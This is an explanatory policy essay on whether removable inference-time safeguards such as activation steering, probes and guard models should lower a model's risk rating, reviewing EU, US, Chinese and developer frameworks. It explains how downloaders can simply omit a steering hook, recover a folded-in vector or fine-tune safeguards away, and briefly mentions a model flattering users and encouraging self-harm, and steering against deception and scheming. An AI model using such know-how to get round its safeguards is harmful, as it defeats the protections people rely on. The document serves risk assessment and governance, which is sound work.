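# Should removable inference-time interventions count as safety mitigations?

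## What inference-time interventions are and what it means to credit them

Inference is the process of running an artificial intelligence (AI) model, which takes in a prompt and produces text. An inference-time intervention is a check or change made during that process, rather than something the model has learned and stored in its parameters. Developers use these interventions as safeguards, for instance to screen prompts for requests about weapons or to push the model's internal state towards refusing such requests. Most of these safeguards are separate from the model, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without them.

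Regulators, developers' safety policies and model cards (the documents developers publish alongside a model) all deal with the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. When outsiders can download the model or host it on their own servers, it is debatable whether a safeguard they can leave out should lower the model's risk rating.

### Weights, activations and one steering step

A model's weights are numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "parameters" for weights and biases, and defines them as the learned numerical components that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, and a person who downloads a model gets its parameters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone may download.

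A language model computes its activations afresh for each piece of text and discards them afterwards. Today's language models consist of a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers that represents the context so far. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the standard name, the residual stream, for the representation that passes from layer to layer. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic operation inside a layer as Wh + b, where h is the incoming activations, W is the matrix of weights that multiplies them, and b is the bias, a list of numbers that is the same for every input.

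Steering interrupts this calculation at a chosen layer. The software running the model takes the activation h and replaces it:

h → h + αv

Here v is a direction, a list of numbers the same length as h that researchers have linked to some behaviour, and α is a number that sets the strength. The remaining layers then process the shifted activation as if the model had produced it. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour. If α is too far from zero, the output becomes incoherent.

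The usual way to find v is to subtract one average activation from another. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) describes collecting one set of prompts that bring out the wanted behaviour and another set that bring out the unwanted one, running both through the model, recording the activations at one layer, and subtracting the second set's average from the first's. Suppose a layer has only three numbers. The average activation is (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) over prompts that the model refuses and (0.5, 1.0, 0.5) over prompts that it answers. The difference, v = (0.5, 1.0, 0), is a candidate "refusal direction". If a new prompt produces h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the operator has set α to 2, the next layer receives h + αv = (3.0, 1.0, 0.5). Real layers are much wider (4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B), but the addition works the same way.

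*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) compares several of the many variants. Activation Addition uses a single pair of contrasting prompts and adds the vector at one token (a word or fragment of a word). Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token the model generates. Another method works on attention heads, the smaller units within a layer that relate tokens to one another. Researchers can also learn v by training instead of computing it from contrasts. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) did this with reinforcement learning in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, keeping every original weight frozen. Each method produces a short list of numbers that something has to add while the model runs, and this shared feature matters more here than the differences between the methods.

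An inference-time intervention is ordinary code. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses a "forward hook", a small function that attaches to one block of the running network and alters the block's output. In IBM's steering toolkit, the intervention's strength is a setting, which the documentation page *Inference-Time Intervention (ITI)* lists with a default of 15.0 for one early Llama model. Another setting controls which tokens to steer: all of them, only those after the prompt, the last few, or those from a given position on.

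Leaving out the step restores the original model exactly, because W and b never changed. Without the addition, the next layer receives h, and every later layer computes what it would have in the original model. No retraining is necessary. "Removal" is a slightly misleading word, because a person who downloads the weights and loads them into standard software without the hook never had the safeguard. Steering affects a copy of the model only if somebody installs it on that copy.

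### Where each kind of safeguard lives

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations to detect something, such as a harmful request. It can use the same direction as steering. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* notes that, in one method, the same vector v can be added or subtracted for control, or used as a classifier by measuring how far an activation points along it. A probe changes nothing by itself, so other software has to act on its score, for example by blocking the answer or alerting a person. Steering and probes together make up representation-level control, meaning any safeguard that reads or changes internal activations.

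A guard model is a separate model that screens the prompts going into another model or the answers coming out, without using that model's internals. It needs its own computing power.

Unlike inference-time interventions, weight-level safeguards are built into the model's parameters during training. The familiar example is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the finished weights hold less of the knowledge a misuser would want. Bengio and colleagues organise their survey of safeguards around this boundary, separating those "baked into the model parameters" from external monitoring and control during deployment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* draws a similar line between defences that users cannot easily separate from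 the model and defences that a developer ships alongside it.

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it lives | How someone with the weights goes without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Shifts activations towards or away from a behaviour | Serving software, plus a small file holding v | Runs the model without the extra step |
| Probe | Reads activations and gives a score | Serving software, plus a small classifier | Does not run it, or ignores the score |
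| Guard model | Screens prompts or answers | A second model | Does not load the second model |
| Weight-level safeguard | Changes what the model itself tends or is able to produce | The model's parameters | Retrains or edits the parameters |

"Serving software" in the table means the program that loads the weights onto processors, feeds prompts to the model and returns its answers. Further training or direct editing can also remove weight-level safeguards, but that takes a deliberate act. The other three are absent unless someone runs them.

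### How a steering vector can end up in the weights

The boundary is less firm than it looks in the table. Adding steering to the layer's output gives Wh + b + αv. Neither b nor αv depends on the input, so they combine into one fixed list, giving Wh + (b + αv). Xu and colleagues use this identity to treat steering, like fine-tuning (further training on new data), as a special case of changing a model's parameters. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide, a steering vector alters only 4,096 parameters, while an update to a full square weight matrix and its bias would alter about 16.8 million.

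A developer can therefore compute b + αv once, save it in the model file and publish the result. Anyone who loads the file gets a steered model without needing a hook or special software. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced a steering method for making models more truthful and described how to write the method's fixed shift into the model's bias terms. A stand-alone version of Llama 2 edited this way followed.

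The equivalence has limits. A bias acts on every token, including those in the prompt, so it cannot reproduce steering that acts at only one position. It also cannot reproduce steering that switches on when a probe fires, because that offset is not constant. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) states that weights cannot absorb even a constant offset, but its derivation covers weight matrices and leaves out biases. The objection still matters somewhat in practice, because Llama models have no bias terms in the relevant layers and a developer has to add them.

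Other forms of steering can be folded into the weight matrices. Projection steering removes the component of an activation along a unit direction d, and Glass and colleagues show that replacing W with W − dd⊤W gives the same result with no extra computation at inference. *WAQS* (2026) extends the idea to a type of steering whose shift varies with the input, and folds that into the weights as well.

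So the same intervention can be an inference-time safeguard in one release and a weight-level one in the next, and the label alone doesn't determine how much it should count. But when the vector is in the weights file, people get the steered model by default and must do something to remove the steering. How much work that takes depends on the form of the edit. If the vector is stored as a bias term that the original model lacked, they can set that term to zero. If it was added to an existing bias, a downloader sees only the sum. But for an edit at a single layer, the contrast recipe still recovers v and leaves only its strength to guess, because adding the same constant to every activation doesn't change the difference between two averages. Projection is harder to reverse exactly, because the new matrix no longer contains the part of W that lay along d. Putting the edit in the weights gives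 no protection if the developer has also published the unedited file.

### Who controls the serving software

For safeguards that stay outside the file, everything depends on who runs the model. Three settings cover most cases.

In the first, the developer runs the model and outsiders' programs send it prompts and receive answers through an application programming interface (API). Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, points out that the developer then keeps both the weights and the software that runs them. A user can try to get round a steering vector with clever prompts but cannot switch it off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that hosting lets the developer monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model. OpenAI used the last of these powers in April 2025, when it reverted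 an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, whose release nobody could have reversed in the same way.

A third-party host is a company that runs someone else's model, usually an open-weight one, on servers it controls and sells access to it. The host is then the deployer, the term for whoever runs a model in a product or service. Its customers are in much the same position as users of the developer's API, because they see only prompts and answers. The developer may have published a steering vector and instructions for using it, but the host decides whether to install the vector, at what strength, and whether to keep it after a software upgrade. Bengio and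 colleagues count cloud providers, developers and hosting platforms as separate actors with separate chances to manage risk, and observe that limited information passes between them. Unlike hosts, sites that only distribute model files control who can download a copy but not how anyone runs it.

Self-hosting means running the model oneself on infrastructure that the developer does not control, such as a laptop or rented machines in a data centre. The user is also the deployer and has direct access to the serving software. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the developer loses all of its powers over each downloaded copy. A stolen closed model would be in the same position, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

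An open-weight model can be in all three settings at the same time. The developer may serve it with steering on, one host may do the same, another may serve it without steering, and thousands of people may run the weights at home without steering.

### What credit means

Credit is the reduction in assessed risk that a framework or regulator allows for a safeguard. The idea comes from a two-step procedure in frontier safety frameworks, the published rules developers use to decide when a model is too risky to build or release and what safeguards it would need. According to Bengio and colleagues, these frameworks commonly require developers to test the model's capabilities before any mitigation, then analyze residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards take effect.

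Version 1.1 of Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, bars the release of a model rated "High" risk but allows the release of one rated "Moderate", with appropriate security measures and mitigations. Suppose a developer tests a new model without safeguards and finds that it would give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, which puts it at High. The developer then finds a refusal direction, adds steering at one layer and repeats the test. The model now gives almost no help, and the residual risk looks Moderate. The weights are the same in both tests, so whether the developer may release the model depends on whether the steering counts as a mitigation.

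The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between the two test results. Crediting an intervention means assuming that the people who actually use the model will get the safer version. On the developer's API, this depends on what the developer does, but if people can download the model, it is a prediction about whether they will keep the intervention in place.

The difficulty is partly in deciding what is being rated. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as filters and an interface. The developer's second test in the example was of a system, but someone who downloads the weights receives a model. Credit can reflect this difference. An assessor could rate the same model Moderate behind an API and High as a download, or could allow a smaller reduction for a safeguard that only some deployers will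 keep. An assessor could also require a safeguard without giving it any credit, much as a building code might require smoke alarms but not let the builder use cheaper, more flammable walls because of them. A model that would rate Moderate with no safeguards can be released without any credit, so the dispute matters in practice only for models that a safeguard moves across a threshold.

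## What laws, codes and official guidance say about removable safeguards

The European Union has the most detailed official rules on when safeguards make a model acceptable to release. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers (companies that put models on the EU market) of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Providers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to meet those duties, although following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers mitigations. Its chairs assumed while drafting it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

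Developers who publish a model's weights are still subject to these rules. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, free, open-source models are exempt from the Code's documentation duties only if they pose no systemic risk. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a report that Mistral, a French company known for open-weight models, had committed to the Code.

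### Steering and the Code's definition of a model

Recital (b) limits the chapter to providers of models and excludes AI systems. The hook that performs steering is usually in the serving software, which is part of a system. A strict reader could therefore argue that steering is a feature of the developer's product and doesn't mitigate any risk from the model.

The same recital undercuts that reading. Signatories accept that they should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the software that may surround the model and the computing power available at inference, because these affect how well mitigations work. Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, also lists filtering inputs and outputs as an example, and filtering happens entirely outside the weights. If a filter qualifies, it is hard to see why steering would not. Steering also fits another listed example,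 changing a model's behaviour in the interests of safety, and the list ends with an open category for emerging techniques. The chapter does not name steering, and it mentions activations only once, as something evaluators may need to inspect.

The glossary has more practical effect than the recital. It treats one model as having many versions, some of which may differ only in their mitigations. For risk assessment, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk. The European Commission's text expressly includes versions with "limited or no safety and/or security mitigations" that are counterparts of the most advanced versions. A steered model and its unsteered counterpart are therefore versions of one model, and a developer cannot leave the unsteered version out of its assessment by declaring the steered one the product. The definition leaves some room for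 argument because it applies "generally" and as the context requires.

When a model is served through an API, the unsteered version stays on the developer's servers, where staff or a thief might reach it. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect it with security measures such as encryption and access controls. That duty ends once the developer publishes the model's parameters, which also makes the unsteered version public.

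### Robustness and the release strategy

Measure 5.1 contains the chapter's main test for a safeguard. Mitigations must be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and signatories must take the model's release and distribution strategy into account. The measure's two examples of adversarial pressure are fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

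Leaving out a steering hook is neither of these attacks, but they are only examples, and recital (i) directs signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A developer might still argue that a user who never installed the hook has not attacked anything, but it would be strange to require a safeguard to withstand retraining yet accept one that disappears when the user skips a line of code.

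One item in the measure's list of examples, however, seems to support counting removable safeguards, and it gives a developer the best textual basis for claiming credit for one. Besides input and output filters, the list includes "offering tools for other actors to use" to reduce systemic risk. A steering vector published alongside open weights, with code to apply it, is such a tool, and so is a guard model that hosts can download.

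The examples must still meet the test at the start of the measure. An output filter may be robust enough behind an API, where users cannot switch it off, but inadequate for a model that people run at home. The same list includes restricting API access to vetted users and initially withholding the parameters from download, so choosing not to publish weights is itself a mitigation under the Code. The chapter sets out no assumption about how many hosts will install a published tool, so a developer that relies on a published steering vector has to provide its own evidence of how many will.

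Özcan and colleagues read the Code as encouraging open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards applied before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because monitoring a model after publication is difficult. The safety chapter has no separate robustness standard for open weights, so the emphasis they describe comes from applying the general test to copies the developer no longer controls.

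### Acceptance decisions and the safety margin

Under Measure 4.1, signatories sort each systemic risk into tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must define the tiers by the model's capabilities, and may add other measures, such as its propensities (what it tends to do). Steering that makes a model refuse questions about pathogens mainly changes a propensity, since the knowledge is still in the weights. A developer whose tiers depend on capabilities alone would probably put the model in the same tier with or without steering. The steering would count later, when the developer decides whether a model in that tier, with its safeguards, poses an acceptable risk.

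That decision has to include a safety margin. The European Commission's text lists mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" among the uncertainties the margin must take into account. A missing steering hook is a deactivated mitigation. The clause presupposes that a mitigation can count for something even if someone might deactivate it, since otherwise no margin for deactivation would be needed.

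Some invented numbers show how far the margin can stretch. Suppose a developer scores the risk from its model at 10 if everyone ran it unsteered and 2 if everyone ran it steered, and considers anything up to 4 acceptable. Let p be the share of risky use that takes place without steering. The overall risk is then

10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p

which stays at or below 4 only if p is no more than 0.25. Behind an API, p may be close to zero. For a download, the share that matters is the share among people likely to cause serious harm. If 95% of commercial hosts keep the steering on, that is little comfort when the person trying to make a weapon runs the model on rented machines. As p approaches 1, the margin has to absorb the whole benefit of steering and the credit falls to nothing. The chapter prescribes no such formula, and signatories may express their estimates as scores, matrices, probabilities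 or in words.

If the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 bars the signatory from proceeding until it has made the risk acceptable. Its options include adding mitigations, tightening licences or usage restrictions, and withdrawing or recalling the model. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so an open-weight developer has to judge the risk correctly before release.

### Testing with the safeguard switched off

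The chapter also counts removability among the causes of risk. Appendix 1.3.3 lists features and circumstances that can give rise to systemic risk, including release and distribution strategies and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". Both apply to steering in an open release. The list is not exhaustive, so it could also cover a user who never installed the hook, even if the word "adversarial" does not describe them. Such a user ends up with the same unsteered model as an attacker.

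Appendix 3.2 governs elicitation, which means drawing out the full range of what a model can do. Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the potential misusers in the scenario they are studying. If the scenario involves a malicious user with a downloaded copy, the evaluators have to run the weights without the hook, and probably fine-tune them too. Signatories must also test the model in a setting that matches how they expect people to use it, including similar software and tools. A developer that serves its model through an API and also publishes the weights would therefore need results for both settings.

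Appendix 3.3 requires developers to test safeguards as thoroughly as their reliance on them warrants. A company that would release its model even without steering can test the steering lightly. If the release decision depends on steering, the company must examine whether it works as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. When the steering runs in a hook separate from published weights, the developer already knows that any user can deactivate it.

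Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should have access, as appropriate, to the model's activations and other internal quantities, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Measure 3.5 extends access to that version to independent outside evaluators after release, unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment. Publishing the parameters is one permitted way to grant this access, but it also lets everyone else use the unsteered model.

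### What developers must report

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Measure 7.3 requires the report to compare the systemic risk with mitigations in place to the risk with the model fully elicited. This comparison resembles the safety gap, expressed as a difference in risk. A developer that believes steering closes the gap must still report both risks.

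Measure 7.1 also requires a description of each version on the market, including how their mitigations and risks differ. A company offering a steered API and an unsteered download would have to describe both. It must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. For steering, the important assumption is that hosts and users will keep the hook that applies it.

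Measure 7.2 is the hardest clause for a developer that relies on removable safeguards. It requires the report to justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and to state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. If the justification for an open release is that steering suppresses dangerous answers, one such condition is that people run the weights without steering. The developer can foresee this on the day of release, and it will probably happen within hours. Under Measure 7.6, the occurrence of a listed condition is an example of grounds for updating the report, so the developer would be releasing the model based on a justification it expected to revise almost immediately.

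Appendix 2.2 lets a developer avoid a full assessment on the grounds that its new model is no more dangerous than one already on the market, but only if there are no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. If the earlier model is available only through an API with steering, and people can download the new one and run it without steering, the missing steering is such a difference.

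After release, signatories must monitor how their models behave. The European Commission's examples include watching software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use. These methods might show that an unsteered copy has become popular, but they would reveal little about how a particular person uses it on a private machine.

These clauses make it very difficult to justify an open release by relying on steering alone, though none forbids it outright. Steering is easier to justify as a supplement to other mitigations, particularly where the developer can show that most of the risk comes from use through hosts that will keep the steering in place. The chapter does not specify how much steering can contribute as a supplement, or what agreements with hosts a developer would need. Recital (e) does encourage cooperation with licensees and with companies that modify the model,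 some of which may take on provider duties of their own.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, defined post-training modification to include removing safeguards against hazardous misuse, as well as fine-tuning a model, giving it tools and combining it with other software. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to describe how their testing assessed the risks of such modifications.

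The bill also assigned responsibility for changed copies. The original developer would have had to assess the risks of unmodified copies and copies changed without fine-tuning, since both counted as derivatives of the original model. Anyone who fine-tuned a model with enough computing power (initially set at 3 × 10^25 operations) would have created a new model and taken on the developer's duties. Leaving out a steering hook uses no training computation, so the original developer's assessment would still have had to cover an unsteered copy.

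SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, takes a lighter approach based on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, reviews whether they are adequate before deployment and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. The act does not define mitigations or distinguish those in a model's weights from those in the surrounding software.

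Open-weight releases still fall within SB 53, because deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify, copy or combine with other software. But the act has no equivalent of the EU's robustness test or safety margin, so a developer could count steering as a mitigation in an open release if its own framework allowed it. The main constraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. A company would be taking a legal risk if it described steering as protection against misuse of a downloadable model without mentioning that downloaders can omit it, although the act does not address that case specifically.

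New York's RAISE Act has moved towards the Californian model. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for tests of whether someone could modify a model, or combine it with other software, in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. It also prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed to replace much of this with published frameworks and incident reporting similar to SB 53's. The amendments removed the duty to test for modification, which was the part of the original text most relevant to steering, and left the treatment of removable safeguards largely to each developer's framework.

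### Federal guidance and agreements in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes voluntary guidance for companies. Its draft AI 800-1, on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, went to a second public consultation in January 2025. The draft covers testing whether malicious users can get around a model's safeguards, and the difficulty of reversing a release once the weights are widely available. Both points count against giving much weight to a removable safeguard, but the draft lets each developer set its own risk tolerance. NIST AI 800-4, from March 2026, surveys the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after deployment and creates no system for crediting safeguards.

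In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare, 2026). MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review "apparently excludes" open-weight models, including widely used Chinese models and American ones from companies such as Meta and Reflection AI. The exclusion is uncertain because the administration has released little information about the programme.

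The exclusion can apply to one of a company's models but not another. Meta served Muse Spark 1.1 only through its API, and in August 2026 it planned to release the weights of the newer Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy objects that deciding to publish weights should not excuse Meta from testing rigorously or from reducing the risk that a model attacks outside systems. Oddly, the US review apparently covers only models whose steering users cannot switch off.

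MacCarthy also defends safety rules for open weights against the objection that users can strip out the safeguards, in some cases within minutes. He replies that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, by fine-tuning them or by distillation, which means training another model on their outputs. In his view, developers should not leave safeguards out just because users can remove them. This is a good argument for requiring safeguards, but not for giving them credit. The comparison with closed models is also weak for steering, because an API customer cannot remove it.

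The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Several of these companies, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published open-weight models, which their auditors could examine. It is unclear from the list of signatories whether auditors must do so, or how they should count a safeguard that downloaders can omit. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, due by 31 January 2027, could clarify this. No Chinese developer is on the list, although Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models.

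### China's Framework 3.0

*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is official guidance from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. Under the heading of unreliable safety mechanisms, it lists the risks that others may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. A separate entry warns that attackers may tamper directly with a model's weights.

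Developers of open-weight models also cannot repair every copy, which is a separate problem from removal. If researchers find that a steering vector misses some dangerous requests, a developer that serves its model through an API can replace the vector for every user that day. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that updates to open-weight models work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. A host could therefore leave steering switched on but still use the faulty vector, and a rating that assumed the corrected one would be too favourable.

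The framework criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models because the rules are opaque, outsiders have difficulty auditing them and users cannot adjust them. It therefore does not present closed models as the safe alternative. The same criticisms apply to steering behind an API, where a customer may not know that the developer is steering the model. Outsiders may find it more difficult to check claims about a safeguard when the developer controls deployment, even though that control makes the safeguard harder to remove.

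TC260 grades risk by factors that include the setting in which people use a system, its level of intelligence and the scale of use, and matches countermeasures to the grade. It also calls for separate responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users. This division suits removable safeguards because a service provider can keep steering switched on when the original developer no longer has control. The entry on open-source models identifies a weakness but does not specify how much an assessor should discount a safeguard because of it.

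Concern about open models in these documents predates the current version. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in Framework 2.0, which the committee released in September 2025. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee also recommends that open-source developers and communities cooperate more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations. Like removable safeguards, these recommendations depend on people downstream behaving responsibly.

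The committee issued Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of China's internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement on the Xinhua news agency's website. The framework is not binding. In an interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. China also has binding rules. Özcan and colleagues note that its 2023 measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but concentrate on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

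To credit safeguards under the framework, a regulator would need reliable tests of them. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the internet regulator, acknowledged in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that routine professional testing of safety guardrails is still missing and urgently needed. The EU chapter assigns such testing to the developer and calls for more of it the more the developer relies on the safeguard.

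### How the texts compare

| Text | Does it mention removal? | Whom does it bind? | Does it allow credit for a removable safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: Safety and Security chapter | Yes, as a source of risk and as a reason for a safety margin | Signatories, which join voluntarily; the AI Act duties behind it are binding | Yes, if the safeguard is robust enough for the release strategy; very little for an open release that depends on steering alone |
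| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Yes, as a form of post-training modification | Nobody; it would have bound developers of the largest models | It set no amount, but developers would have had to assess copies without the safeguard |
| California SB 53 | Not as a test for mitigations | Mainly large frontier developers | Leaves the decision to the developer's published framework, subject to a ban on misleading statements |
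| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Not as a test for mitigations; the 2025 bill had a duty to test for modification | Large frontier developers | Largely leaves the decision to the developer's framework |
| NIST AI 800-1 (second draft) | Covers ways round safeguards and the difficulty of reversing a release | Nobody; voluntary guidance | Leaves the decision to the developer's tolerance for risk |
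| NIST AI 800-4 | Concerns monitoring after deployment | Nobody; a survey of problems | Sets no rule on credit |
| US pre-release access framework (June 2026) | Full terms not public; apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy | Participating companies, voluntarily | No public rule |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Unsettled; control standards due January 2027 | Six companies, voluntarily | Unsettled |
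| TC260: Framework 3.0 | Yes, as a weakness of open-source models | Nobody directly; regulators can use it as a yardstick | The clause on removal sets no amount |

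## How developers' safety frameworks and model cards count them

The rules leave so much to developers' judgement that, in practice, developers settle most cases in their own documents. They usually rate a model before applying any mitigations, so steering can count as a mitigation only later, when they decide whether the safeguards make a planned release acceptable.

### Meta's ratings before and after safeguards

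Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced an earlier framework in April 2026, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Staff usually test a version of the model without safety mitigations. Two executives then rate the model as "critical", "high", or "moderate or lower". A high rating means deploying the model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, for example by helping a small group with limited skills do the laboratory work for a known biological weapon.

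The rating determines how closely Meta guards the weights. After assigning the rating, Meta adds mitigations, tests them and judges the residual risk. Under Version 2, Meta can deploy a model with a high rating if mitigations reduce its risk to that of a moderate model. The earlier framework ruled this out. Meta also lowered the bar for a high rating, which used to require that a model "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. More models will probably be rated high as a result and need safeguards before release, so the rules for crediting safeguards matter more than they did in 2025.

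Both weight-level and removable safeguards can count as mitigations. For chemical and biological risks, Meta lists safety training as well as refusal systems that block dangerous outputs after deployment. For cyber risks, it retests capable models with the system-level mitigations available in the planned deployment, such as input and output classifiers, rate limits and identity checks. Steering is not among its examples. If the planned deployment is a downloadable model, rate limits don't count, because nobody can enforce them. It is less clear whether classifiers count, because Meta can publish one with the weights but each user decides whether to run it.

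For chemical and biological risks, Meta gives a numerical example of an acceptable result for models rated above moderate. On BioTIER, which tests whether a model refuses to give information that could support the development of biological weapons, at least 80% of responses must be refusals or otherwise safe, and at least 40% must be safe under all the attacks in a typical set. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier models or deployments. It also requires strong evidence that the mitigated model is no more dangerous than one rated moderate. A model could still meet the 40% figure while giving unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack.

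### Retraining a safeguard away and leaving it out

Meta's results under attack depend on which attacks it tries. For closed deployments, it considers skilled and motivated attackers who can send prompts through an API. If it plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour with further training. Its examples do not include someone who downloads the weights and runs them without an add-on safeguard.

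In a hypothetical example, a model with a high rating responds safely to 25% of BioTIER questions without steering and 90% with it, and the best jailbreak reduces the steered model's score to 50%. The model passes both parts of Meta's test if all the attacks are prompts. It fails if one of the attacks is to run the weights without the steering hook, because its score under that attack is 25%.

Other parts of Meta's framework make it hard to argue that someone who omits the hook falls outside its adversary model, though a literal reader could say so because that person does no training. Meta offers its adversaries as examples and wants realistic scenarios "rather than a fixed enumeration of attack techniques". Mitigations have to withstand attacks that are realistic for the deployment strategy, and the most realistic attack on a published steering vector is not to install it. An attacker with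 the skill to retrain a model can also load it without a hook. Meta also tests models without mitigations, so it should already know how the unsteered version behaves.

The framework therefore probably covers attackers who leave out the intervention, but only by implication. This is a weakness because Meta lists adversarial prompts, jailbreaks and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, as its methods for testing mitigations. A team could apply all of these to a steered model without testing the unsteered version, which a serious attacker would run.

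Meta's deployment rules also give reason not to rely on steering in an open release. Meta can rate a model critical if it would uniquely enable a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". A very dangerous model might therefore be critical if released for download but not if served through an API. For cyber risks, Meta rates each deployment scenario separately and fine-tunes the model during testing if it intends to publish the weights. The same model could be rated moderate on an API and high as a download, even before counting its safeguards.

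Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and also teach it new skills. When Meta considers an open release, it now trains the model in the dangerous domain to estimate the upper limit of what it could do. Omitting a steering vector, by contrast, reveals only what the model could already do.

Meta did less in 2025, when its preparedness report on Code World Model, an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code, left malicious fine-tuning out of the assessment. Meta concluded that the model posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem, and it published the weights. This conclusion was mainly about the model's capabilities, so Meta did not need to count a removable safeguard. But it applied to the model as Meta had trained it, and other people could train it further. Version 2 of Meta's framework commits the company to including malicious fine-tuning in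 its tests of future open releases. Meta must also update its published report on a model if it later moves that model from closed to open deployment.

### OpenAI's steering examples

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "activation steering" among the safeguards that could stop malicious users from getting dangerous help. A separate list, about models that act against their developers' intentions, includes steering to control deception and scheming. OpenAI describes the lists as illustrative, notes that many of the techniques need further research and does not commit to using any of them. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework, which dates from April 2025, was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

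OpenAI lists activation steering as possible support for a claim it calls robustness, which is that users cannot cause severe harm because they cannot draw the necessary capability out of the model. Steering might support that claim when the model is served through an API. If users can download the model and only steering suppresses the capability, the claim is false, because they can run the weights without steering.

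OpenAI's suggested robustness tests include public rewards for finding jailbreaks and red teaming that records the resources a successful attack took. A red team with the model's weights would need almost no resources to omit the hook that applies steering, so steering would do very poorly on the second test. A red team working only through an API would not discover this weakness.

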